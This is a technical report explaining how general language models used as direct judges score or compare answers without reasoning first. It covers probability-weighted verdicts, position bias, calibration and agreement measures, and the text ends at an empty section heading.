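# Reliability of general language models that judge answers without reasoning first

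## What a direct judge is

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software running it picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. A model trained only on raw text may follow a question with another question. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, teaches the model to do what a prompt asks, so it can grade an answer when asked to.

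Researchers call the use of a language model to judge answers "LLM-as-a-judge". The answers usually come from other language models, and the judge stands in for a human rater. It gives a verdict, which is either a score or a choice between answers, and may also write a rationale to justify that verdict. A direct judge is a general instruction-tuned model that gives its verdict before writing any reasoning, or without writing any. Any weighing of the answers therefore has to happen inside the network, between reading the prompt and producing the verdict.

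The practice took shape in the spring of 2023, when the team behind Vicuna, an open chatbot, used GPT-4 to score chatbots in a blog post. Two papers soon gave the idea more support. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap substitute for the crowdworkers who compare pairs of answers. They built 13 simulated annotators from three OpenAI models and a range of prompts, at $6 per thousand comparisons, about a fiftieth of the human price. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions and found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. They saw two advantages in the method, that it scales and that it provides explanations. A direct judge also scales, but its ability to explain its verdicts is in doubt, because it either gives no explanation or writes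 one afterwards, which cannot have produced the verdict.

### Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison

In pointwise scoring the judge sees one answer and gives it a score. A minimal prompt might read:

> Question: Why does bread rise?
> Answer: Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which the dough traps.
> How good is this answer, from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent)? Reply with the number only.

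In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks one:

> Question: Why does bread rise?
> Answer A: Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which the dough traps.
> Answer B: The heat of the oven makes the flour expand.
> Which answer is better? Reply with A or B only.

A pointwise judge scores one answer to a question, while a pairwise judge chooses between two answers. Some pairwise prompts also allow a tie. A pointwise scale can have as few as two values. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), for instance, three small commercial models read a question and a response, then reply with a single Yes or No on whether the response is correct. Either kind of prompt can also include a reference answer for the judge to check against.

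Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because *n* models make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for each question, which is 15 pairs for six models and 1,225 for fifty. Pointwise scoring needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and absolute scores are likely to change more than relative ones when the judge model changes. One can also turn pointwise scores into a pairwise verdict by preferring the answer with the higher score.

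### Four output formats

Whether a judge is direct depends on what it writes and in what order. For the bread question, the possibilities look like this:

| Format | What the judge produces | Direct? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "A" | Yes |
| Verdict, then rationale | "A. It names the gas that makes the dough swell." | Yes |
| Rationale, then verdict | "Answer A names the gas, and B gets the cause wrong. A." | No |
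| Trained reasoning, then verdict | Perhaps hundreds of tokens of working, often out of the user's sight, then "A" | No |

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of hard answer pairs, includes a verdict-only prompt called "Vanilla". Adapted from AlpacaFarm, it forbids any explanation and allows only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)" as a reply. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) also limits the judge to ten tokens and requires a one-word answer. Dubois and colleagues found that ChatGPT often replied that neither answer was better. To get a usable verdict, they lowered the probability of tokens such as "Neither" and "Both" and raised that of the replies they wanted.

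Output that puts a verdict before its rationale is easy to misread as a reasoned judgement. The early Vicuna prompt, for example, asked for two scores on the first line and a comprehensive explanation below. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) criticizes this format because the model writes from left to right, so the scores are fixed before the explanation begins and cannot be based on it. JudgeLM also gives its scores first, so when Tan and colleagues cut its output off after 16 tokens, they lost only the explanation.

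With ordinary decoding, a rationale written after the verdict cannot change it. Beam search is an exception because the software keeps several candidate continuations and finally picks the one that is most probable as a whole, so words after the verdict can still affect which verdict is chosen. For this reason, Tan and colleagues let PandaLM, another verdict-first judge, write up to 150 tokens.

The default MT-Bench prompts belong in the third row of the table. They tell the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict, so the best-known early evidence for language-model judges does not come from direct judges. The Arena-Hard prompt, which Tan and colleagues also tested, tells the judge to write its own answer to the question before comparing the two it is judging.

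At the other extreme, the explanation can be short enough to overlook. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4 fills in a structured record with two fields, a "very brief explanation" and then the verdict. Swapping the fields would make it a direct judge. *Justified or Just Convincing?* also has a version with two prompts, in which the model first reasons for up to 256 tokens and then answers a follow-up prompt with a single Yes or No. That answer looks exactly like a direct verdict, but the model gives it with its earlier reasoning still in context.

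The last row contains models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They do so whether or not the prompt mentions reasoning. The term "reasoning-first judge" covers both these models and ordinary models whose prompt asks for a rationale first.

### Labels that mislead

Many 2026 models reason before answering unless the caller turns reasoning off. An instruction to reply with only A or B restricts just the visible reply, so a model can follow it and still generate a thousand hidden tokens first. Laddha and colleagues set a ten-token limit, but models that always reason, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, used all ten tokens before giving a verdict. The team could test those models only with a budget of 8,192 tokens. Tan and colleagues warn that o1-preview and o1-mini may have ignored their token limits.

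The amount of hidden reasoning also varies widely between models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five leading models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on at a supposedly light setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per call and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639.

The label "non-thinking" can also mislead, because a model in that mode may still reason before giving its verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with thinking switched on and off, using the same prompt. By its estimates, the 4-billion-parameter model in non-thinking mode used between 18% and 30% as much computation to write its output as to read the input. A verdict such as "A" alone would have taken far less, since it is only a few tokens and the input held a question and two full answers.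 The non-thinking judge was therefore very probably writing some explanation as well, and if that explanation came before the verdict, the judge was not direct. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models as legal decision-makers, is a clearer case, because its apparent non-reasoning set-ups for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro still had a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens.

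Some papers test direct judging only in a side experiment. In the main runs of *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judge had to write a detailed explanation first, and only a follow-up required verdicts alone. Papers also use the word "vanilla" differently. Wang and colleagues use it for scores followed by an explanation, and Tan and colleagues use it for a verdict with nothing after it. Readers therefore have to check the output order the prompt demands, the reasoning setting and the token limit to tell whether a result concerns direct judges.

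### Reward models and fine-tuned judges

Results for reward models do not automatically carry over to direct judges, although the two are closely related. A reward model is a language model converted to score answers. Dubois and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to train an instruction-tuned model as a classifier on pairs of answers with the better one marked, then use the classifier's raw output as the score. The resulting model reads a question and an answer and returns a number. It writes no text, so it cannot give a rationale, and it follows no grading instructions beyond what it learned from its training data. A direct judge returns its verdict as text, and a new prompt is enough to change its criteria.

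Fine-tuned judges, such as PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus 2, still write text but have been trained further on examples of judging, either human preferences or verdicts from a stronger model such as GPT-4. Their output formats differ. JudgeLM gives its scores first, Prometheus 2 writes feedback first, and the judges from the company Skywork give only a verdict. None of them is a direct judge as this report uses the term, because none is a general model.

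The extra training can change behaviour a lot. When Tan and colleagues gave the Vanilla prompt to Mistral-7B, a small general model, it chose whichever answer came first in 624 of 700 trials. The 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, which builds on the same model, chose the first answer in 395. Prometheus 2 also writes its feedback before deciding, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference.

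### Uses, and reasons to skip the reasoning

The most visible use is ranking models. AlpacaFarm ranked them by win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which the judge preferred a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval* is a tool for the same kind of ranking. The user supplies a file of instructions and answers, and the program prints a leaderboard.

Researchers also use judges to filter data. While building JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues had to identify a model's correct answers to exam questions, but a simple text-matching script repeatedly marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting. One response correctly chose option I but typed "IIIIi" instead of the five capital letters the instructions required. The team therefore showed GPT-4o-mini each response next to the correct answer, had it return only true or false, and discarded every response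 on which it and the script disagreed.

The third use is training. Dubois and colleagues had their simulated annotators label pairs of answers, flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency, and trained reward models on the result. The ranking of eleven models developed with this simulated feedback was almost the same as with human feedback (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). When a judge is used this way, its errors become part of what the next model learns.

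All three uses involve judging in bulk, and this is where leaving out the reasoning pays. Laddha and colleagues write the cost of a judging run as

*C* = *N*(α*B*<sub>in</sub> + β*B*),

where *N* is the number of judgements, *B*<sub>in</sub> the length of the prompt, *B* the number of tokens the judge may write, and α and β the prices of an input and an output token. A direct judge shrinks *B* to almost nothing. Each configuration in their study took 64,824 judgements. At ten tokens apiece that is about 650,000 output tokens, and at 8,192 it could reach 531 million.

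Few judges use their whole allowance, so the real gap is much smaller. Jayarao and colleagues estimated that their largest model used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation in thinking mode as in non-thinking mode. But their non-thinking judge apparently wrote some text too. Thinking mode used roughly 1.7 to 3.2 times the computation needed to read the prompt alone, which is close to what a true verdict-only judge would use. The saving in time can be larger than the saving in computation, because a model reads a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its own one after another. However, the judge may lose accuracy by not reasoning, and the size of that loss varies with the task.

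The remaining advantage of a direct judge is that its probabilities are more informative than its verdict alone. When the model gives its verdict, it assigns a probability to each option. A judge that puts 55% on A and 45% on B prints the same "A" as one that puts 99% on A, but their probabilities show the difference. If the judge first writes a paragraph in favour of A, most of the probability tends to move to A, and much of that difference disappears.

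## How a verdict is read from the model's probabilities

A direct judge computes its probabilities in a single pass over the prompt. At the last position, where the reply should begin, the network gives every token a number called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*),

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature, here 1 unless stated otherwise. If the logit of "A" is 2.2 higher than that of "B", and all other tokens are negligible, A gets a probability of 0.90. At a temperature of 2 the same logits give 0.75, because a higher temperature evens the probabilities out.

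In practice some probability falls on tokens that are not verdicts, and one verdict can have several spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) handles both problems by adding up the tokens that express each verdict and ignoring the rest:

P(yes) = *q*<sub>yes</sub> / (*q*<sub>yes</sub> + *q*<sub>no</sub>),

where *q*<sub>yes</sub> and *q*<sub>no</sub> are the two totals. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.20 and everything else 0.20. Then P(yes) is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

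### Mode, sampling and mean

The network's work ends with these probabilities, and a separate rule has to turn them into a verdict. One rule takes the likeliest token, the mode of the distribution, which is what software does under "greedy decoding". Another draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A third applies to scores and takes their probability-weighted mean:

E[*s*] = Σ *s* · *p*(*s*).

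Taking the mode or a sample requires only the printed reply, while the mean requires the probabilities themselves. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 and gives them these score distributions:

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Answer 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.80 |

The two answers tie at 4 when compared by mode. Answer 1 is clearly ahead when they are compared by mean, because most of its remaining probability is on 5, while most of answer 2's is on 3. Sampling results vary from run to run. If the software draws one score for each answer, answer 1 wins 52.5% of the time, ties 38.5% of the time, and loses 9% of the time.

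Judge models often give the same answer different scores when their output is sampled. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models score each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent models gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time. The prompts came from Prometheus, whose usual format puts written feedback before the score, so some of this variation may have come from the feedback.

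Which rule is best depends on what counts as an error. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, set out the standard argument. Let *Y* be the score a human would give and *a* the score the judge reports. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *a*)²] = Var(*Y*) + (E[*Y*] − *a*)².

The judge cannot change the variance of *Y*, so the expected squared error is smallest when *a* equals the mean. For answer 1, reporting 4.35 gives an expected squared error of about 0.33, and reporting 4 gives 0.45. If only an exact match with the human score counts, the mode is best, because 4 is right 55% of the time and 4.35 never is. Both results assume that the judge's probabilities match the frequencies of human scores, which they often don't.

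The mean also discards information. Liu and colleagues point out that a judge splitting its probability evenly between 1 and 3 has the same mean as one putting it all on 2.

### How much the mean helps

Weighted scores were in use before anyone had tested them thoroughly. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text with GPT-4, popularized them for language-model judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that the G-Eval paper noted the benefits of the mean but did not compare it with the mode. AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of the leaderboard tool described above, computes its main win rate from the probabilities of a single output token.

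Wang, Zhang and Choi made that comparison with four judges: GPT-4o, the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the fine-tuned judge Prometheus 2. In separate set-ups, each judge scored single answers from 1 to 9, scored two answers in one prompt, and named the better of two answers. Every prompt had two versions, one asking for a brief explanation before the verdict and one asking for only the verdict.

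The test data came from two benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, and each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. The team also used the 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for picking the right winner and half a point for a tie.

Four judges, three tasks, two prompt versions and five test sets make 120 cases, and the mean beat the mode in 92 of them. The cases are far from independent, since the same judges and answers recur throughout, but some of the gains are large. These are the RewardBench accuracies, in percent, when each judge scored one answer at a time:

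| Judge | Explanation first, mode | Explanation first, mean | Verdict only, mode | Verdict only, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

When the judges give scores without an explanation, switching from the mode to the mean adds 4 points for GPT-4o and 7 to 9 for the smaller judges. When they name a winner instead, GPT-4o gains less than one point.

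Most of the gain from using the mean instead of the mode comes from breaking ties. With verdict-only prompts, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs comparing means identified the better answer 72% of the time. A tie already counts as half correct, so the expected gain in accuracy is 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, which is nearly all of the observed 4-point gain. On the other pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate.

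A finer scale did little to reduce ties when the mode, the model's most probable score, was used. When the scale grew from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose slightly, to 20%, and Llama's fell only from 35% to 24%. One likely reason is that models favour round numbers. In one test on the 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each, compared with 0.002 for the numbers next to them.

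Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried rules that penalize uncertainty. When they lowered each answer's scores by a measure of its downside risk before taking the mean, Llama's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.9%, a small gain compared with the one from no longer using the mode.

### Brief reasoning narrows the distribution

The same experiment compares direct verdicts with verdicts given after a brief explanation. When the judges gave scores and the team used the mean, the verdict-only prompt did better in 30 of 40 cases. For single-answer scoring on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. For GPT-4o, the explanation helped slightly with the mode and hurt slightly with the mean.

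Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to sharpening, their term for how writing a rationale first pushes most of the probability onto one verdict. Their measurements fit this account. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distributions on RewardBench was 0.103 without a rationale and 0.039 with one. For Llama, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) ran into the same problem when it tried to use token probabilities to test whether a judge had seriously considered another verdict. The judge had to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict field, so it had already committed to a decision in prose, and the verdict token only repeated it.

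The result reverses when small models choose the better of two answers. When the verdict was read from the mean, removing the explanation lowered Llama's RewardBench accuracy from 74.2% to 68.6% and Mistral's from 63.9% to 59.1%. Prometheus 2 fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o improved from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but lost 1.4 points on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a judge than scoring one, so a weak model gains more from reasoning than it loses from the reduced spread in its probabilities. They recommend verdict-only pairwise comparison for large judges and verdict-only pointwise scoring for small ones.

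This advice comes from a study that used one explanation prompt per task and models from 2023 and 2024. The explanations were short, and none of the four judges was trained to reason at length, so the study does not settle how direct judges compare with modern reasoning models.

The mean's advantage has held up on newer models. Girrbach and colleagues tested judges including Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen3 models, and found that probability-weighted scores matched or beat printed ones on pairwise benchmarks, by up to 5 points on average. Liu and colleagues tested six small models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 8B, with prompts that asked only for a score. Across 30 model-dataset pairs and five score ranges, the mean tracked human ratings better than the mode in most usable runs. Each of the five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, performed best at least once.

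These newer judges are all open models with roughly 70 billion parameters or fewer. The tests do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may gain less from using the mean, just as GPT-4o gained less than the small judges did.

### Averaging the two orders

Probabilities are also useful when a pairwise judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so evaluators commonly ask twice and swap the answers the second time. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The printed verdicts are "A" and then "B", which many evaluators would record as a tie, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 for A. If position adds 0.25 in one order and subtracts it in the other, the average cancels the effect and leaves the judge's underlying preference.

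Wang, Zhang and Choi found that averaging the probability distributions before choosing a verdict helps weak judges most. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose A, B or a tie without giving an explanation. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 52.4%, barely better than guessing, when they took the likeliest verdict for each order of the answers and then combined the two. Accuracy rose to 66.1% when they averaged the two distributions first and then took the likeliest verdict. For GPT-4o, whose verdicts were far more consistent, it rose from 89.3% to 90.3%.

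A probability of 0.65 is weak support for A, so treating it as a clear win is risky. The team also measured squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes most. For Llama, averaging and then declaring a winner raised this error from 0.279 to 0.337, while keeping the averaged preference as a number lowered it to 0.240.

### Reading the wrong token

The software must read the probabilities at the position where the model gives its verdict. Many tools use the first token of the reply, but a model told to answer with one letter may begin with "Both" or "Let's". A forced read still takes whichever verdict letter has the higher probability at that point, even if both are very unlikely. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted verdicts, has the same effect.

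Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often this goes wrong. They showed five small open models pairs of answers in both orders and asked for exactly one character. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always began with a verdict. Three Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, failed to do so in at least one order on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs. The rate depended on details that few papers report. Qwen3-8B began with a verdict on 51% of pairs when the answers were called X and Y, 66% when they were called A and B, and 68% when they were called 1 and 2. On LLMBar, a benchmark of short instruction-following comparisons, it always began with a verdict.

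On the 924 pairs where a model did not comply, the forced read mostly reflected the position of the answers. It chose the same slot in both orders on 829 pairs (89.7%), and on 827 of those it chose the first slot. When the models could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if no verdict had appeared, the share of pairs with the same slot chosen in both orders fell to 47.5%. This comparison does not isolate the reading method, because letting a model write also lets it reason before judging, but it does show that a forced read can greatly exaggerate position bias.

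Overall accuracy differed by less than one point between the two methods in seven of ten conditions, because the models were close to guessing on these pairs with either method. A benchmark score can therefore look normal even when the same readings badly distort the measure of the judge's consistency.

A reply that opens with one verdict letter can end with the other. When Villuri and colleagues let the models continue past the first letter, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 15 of 271 cases, Phi-3.5-mini in 14 of 257, and Llama in none of 300.

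One precaution is to check how often the most likely first token is a verdict, and to let the model generate text only when it isn't. This avoided 85.5% of the generation in these tests. Another is to write the start of the reply for the model. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave their small judges a prefix such as "Rating A:" so that the next token had to be the score. Villuri and colleagues consider such prefixes a plausible remedy but did not test them.

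Scores with more than one digit cause a different error when the model writes them one digit at a time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to rate the coherence of responses from 0 to 100, and a check before the main run showed that the model writes scores this way. Averaging over the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8, and every response would have fallen below the study's coherence threshold without any error message. The study used the printed scores instead. A scale from 1 to 9 also avoids the problem, since each score is a single digit.

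### Does 0.8 mean right 80% of the time?

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with a probability of 0.8, 80% should be correct. To test this, researchers group verdicts by probability and compare each group's average probability with the share of its verdicts that are correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error.

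Landesberg (2026) ran such a test on 490 pairs of answers in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. He compared the token probability of "A" with the probability the judge gave when asked how likely A was to be better. In the table, "observed" is how often A was better.

| Stated range | Token probability, average | Observed | Probability given in words, average | Observed |
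|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The token probabilities were badly overconfident. When the judge gave A a 98% probability, A was better only 61% of the time. The average gap across the five groups was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for the probabilities the judge stated itself. Most of the token probabilities fell in the top or bottom group, so the figures for the middle groups are probably based on few pairs.

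Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability makes the model deliberate about its uncertainty. This is hard to confirm, because a model that prints only a number writes out no more reasoning than one that prints only a letter. The result also comes from one judge on one set of pairs, so it doesn't establish the usual size of the error. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) covers 14 models on JudgeBench and also describes overconfidence as a general problem, but its models include DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer.

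A direct judge's uncertainty still carries some information. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the spread of GPT-4o's verdict-only distributions with how much human raters disagreed about the same MT-Bench pairs, and found rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.27. The judge was somewhat less certain where people disagreed, but the correlation is too weak to identify individual disputed cases.

The mean can help even if the probabilities are not calibrated. A judge ranks two answers correctly if it gives the better one the higher mean, even if both distributions are far too narrow. Calibration matters when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to accept verdicts above 0.9 and send the rest to a human. With the judge in Landesberg's test, that rule would accept a great many wrong verdicts.

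Human labels can help correct a judge's numbers. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) averages the gap between a judge's scores for two answers over both orders of presentation, then fits a curve that converts the gap into a probability that a human would agree. The fitted probabilities were roughly calibrated for most of the judges and datasets it tested. The method uses printed scores instead of token probabilities, but it needs a separate curve for each judge.

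### When the provider hides the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read every probability, but users of a commercial model see only what its provider returns. Villuri and colleagues left out frontier models because, they write, the interfaces to those models do not expose logits. Some commercial interfaces return a partial list of probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* describes one that returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

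Twenty visible tokens are usually enough for a choice between A and B but may not be enough for a long scale. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o score RewardBench answers from 1 to 99 without an explanation, the visible score tokens accounted for only 88% of the probability on average. A mean computed from those tokens leaves out part of the distribution.

Without probabilities, a yes-or-no judge returns only one bit per answer, so many answers tie and cannot be ranked. Printed scores on a long scale are not much better. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values and tied on 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates. GPT-5 can reason before it answers, so this is not a clean test of a judge that answers without reasoning.

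Liu and colleagues measured the loss more directly. They trained a small program to combine the verdicts of six judges and varied its inputs. With only the printed scores, which are the most likely ones, its output had a rank correlation of 0.26 with human ratings. With only the means, the correlation was 0.31, and with both it was 0.37. Adding further summaries of the distributions raised it to 0.38. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the mean alongside the printed score.

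Repeated sampling can recover some of the hidden information, since the average of many sampled scores approaches the mean. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) drew five scores per answer and found that their average agreed with human ratings better than greedy decoding, the median, or majority vote did. But small samples are noisy. In the worked example above, the true gap between the two means is 0.55, and an estimate of it from five samples per answer has a standard error of about 0.37. Halving that error takes twenty samples per answer, which offsets some of the savings from judging without reasoning.

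## How accurate direct judges are

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match a reference label, so it depends on where the labels come from. In some benchmarks, the labels come from people who read two answers and choose the one they prefer. Others use checkable correctness, such as whether an answer matches an answer key or a program passes its tests.

A judge can do well on human preference labels and badly on correctness labels. Suppose someone asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One answer is "$280", which is right. The other lists the three subtotals, then adds 100, 90 and 90 and gets $295. A reader who doesn't redo the addition may prefer the second answer because it includes the working. A judge that also picks the second answer matches the human label but gets the correctness label wrong.

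Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge two answers to a math question, $115 and $295, both of which were wrong. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and repeated that answer's faulty addition in its explanation, although it got the correct total, $280, when it answered the question by itself. So a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge someone else's solution.

For such conflicts, Tan and colleagues rank following the instruction first, factual and logical correctness second, and style third. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the wrong answer "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question. They also argue that crowdworkers are a poor source of labels for hard problems, because people under time pressure may pick the answer that is longer or looks more plausible.

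### How far people agree with each other

No judge can match everyone when people disagree about which answer is better. Zheng and colleagues collected votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties excluded, two people agreed on 81% of first-turn comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85%.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because individuals are sometimes in the minority. Suppose each person sides with the majority view with probability *m*, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

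*m*² + (1 − *m*)²,

which equals 0.81 when *m* is about 0.89. A judge that always gave the majority view would match a random person 89% of the time. This is the best case, in which every pair is equally contentious. In the worst case, people are unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the other 38%. They still agree with each other 81% of the time (0.62 + 0.38/2), but now no judge can do better than 81% either. The highest score that means anything on these votes is therefore somewhere between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4 was already in that range in 2023.

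The 85% figure is generous because it excludes ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. Excluding ties removed 484 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among three options. Agreement also rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, so a test set full of lopsided pairs raises every judge's score. GPT-4 also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so these figures don't measure direct judging.

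People agree more on some tasks than on others. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), people rated sentences on a seven-point scale, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The model judges, all reasoning models, also did worse on toxicity. Their average error exceeded half a point in 83% of the toxicity set-ups and 3% of the sentiment ones.

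### Errors in the labels

Labels for checkable facts can be wrong too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6, using light reasoning, with JEV, a commercial model that returns only decisions and their probabilities. One test used HaluEval, in which the judge decides whether a supplied passage supports an answer. A team member who could see neither the labels nor the verdicts rechecked the disputed items in a sample of 240 answers. Correcting the labels reduced JEV's errors from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4, raising their accuracies from about 87% to 95.8% and 98.3%, respectively.

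The labels in JudgeBench were much more reliable. GPT-6 and JEV disagreed on 69 of its pairs, and human checking supported GPT-6 on 57 of them, JEV on one, and neither on 11. This is consistent with JudgeBench taking its labels from answer keys and program tests.

Another problem arises when judges help create the labels they are scored against. In another test, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to very hard questions, using sixty combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. The models were given the correct answers. When at least 90% of the combinations agreed, the majority verdict became the reference label. Vaugrante and Hagendorff settled the remaining 47 cases by hand. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but all sixty combinations agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so by definition none could be wrong on those.

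### Measures that allow for chance

Two raters can agree often just because both favour the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall habits but chose at random. Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80% of pairs. If both choose A half the time, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If both choose A 80% of the time, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is only 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

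In pairwise tests that shuffle the answers, A and B are each the right choice about equally often, so kappa adds little information beyond accuracy. Kappa matters more for yes-or-no verdicts on single answers. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that replies "correct" every time is 90% accurate but has a kappa of 0.

Balanced accuracy deals with the same problem by averaging sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for language-model judges and explains it through Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

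Reporting the two rates separately also shows whether a judge errs more by passing wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors that consist of passing a wrong answer. Changing the model moved leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points, while accuracy hardly changed. If two judges with the same accuracy filtered the same dataset, the more lenient one would keep more wrong answers and discard fewer correct ones.

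For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge puts the answers in the same order as people do and 0 when there is no relation. It does not measure whether the scores are too high or too low. A judge that gives every answer two points more than people do still has a correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not justify a rule such as "reject anything below 6".

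### How a benchmark treats the two orders

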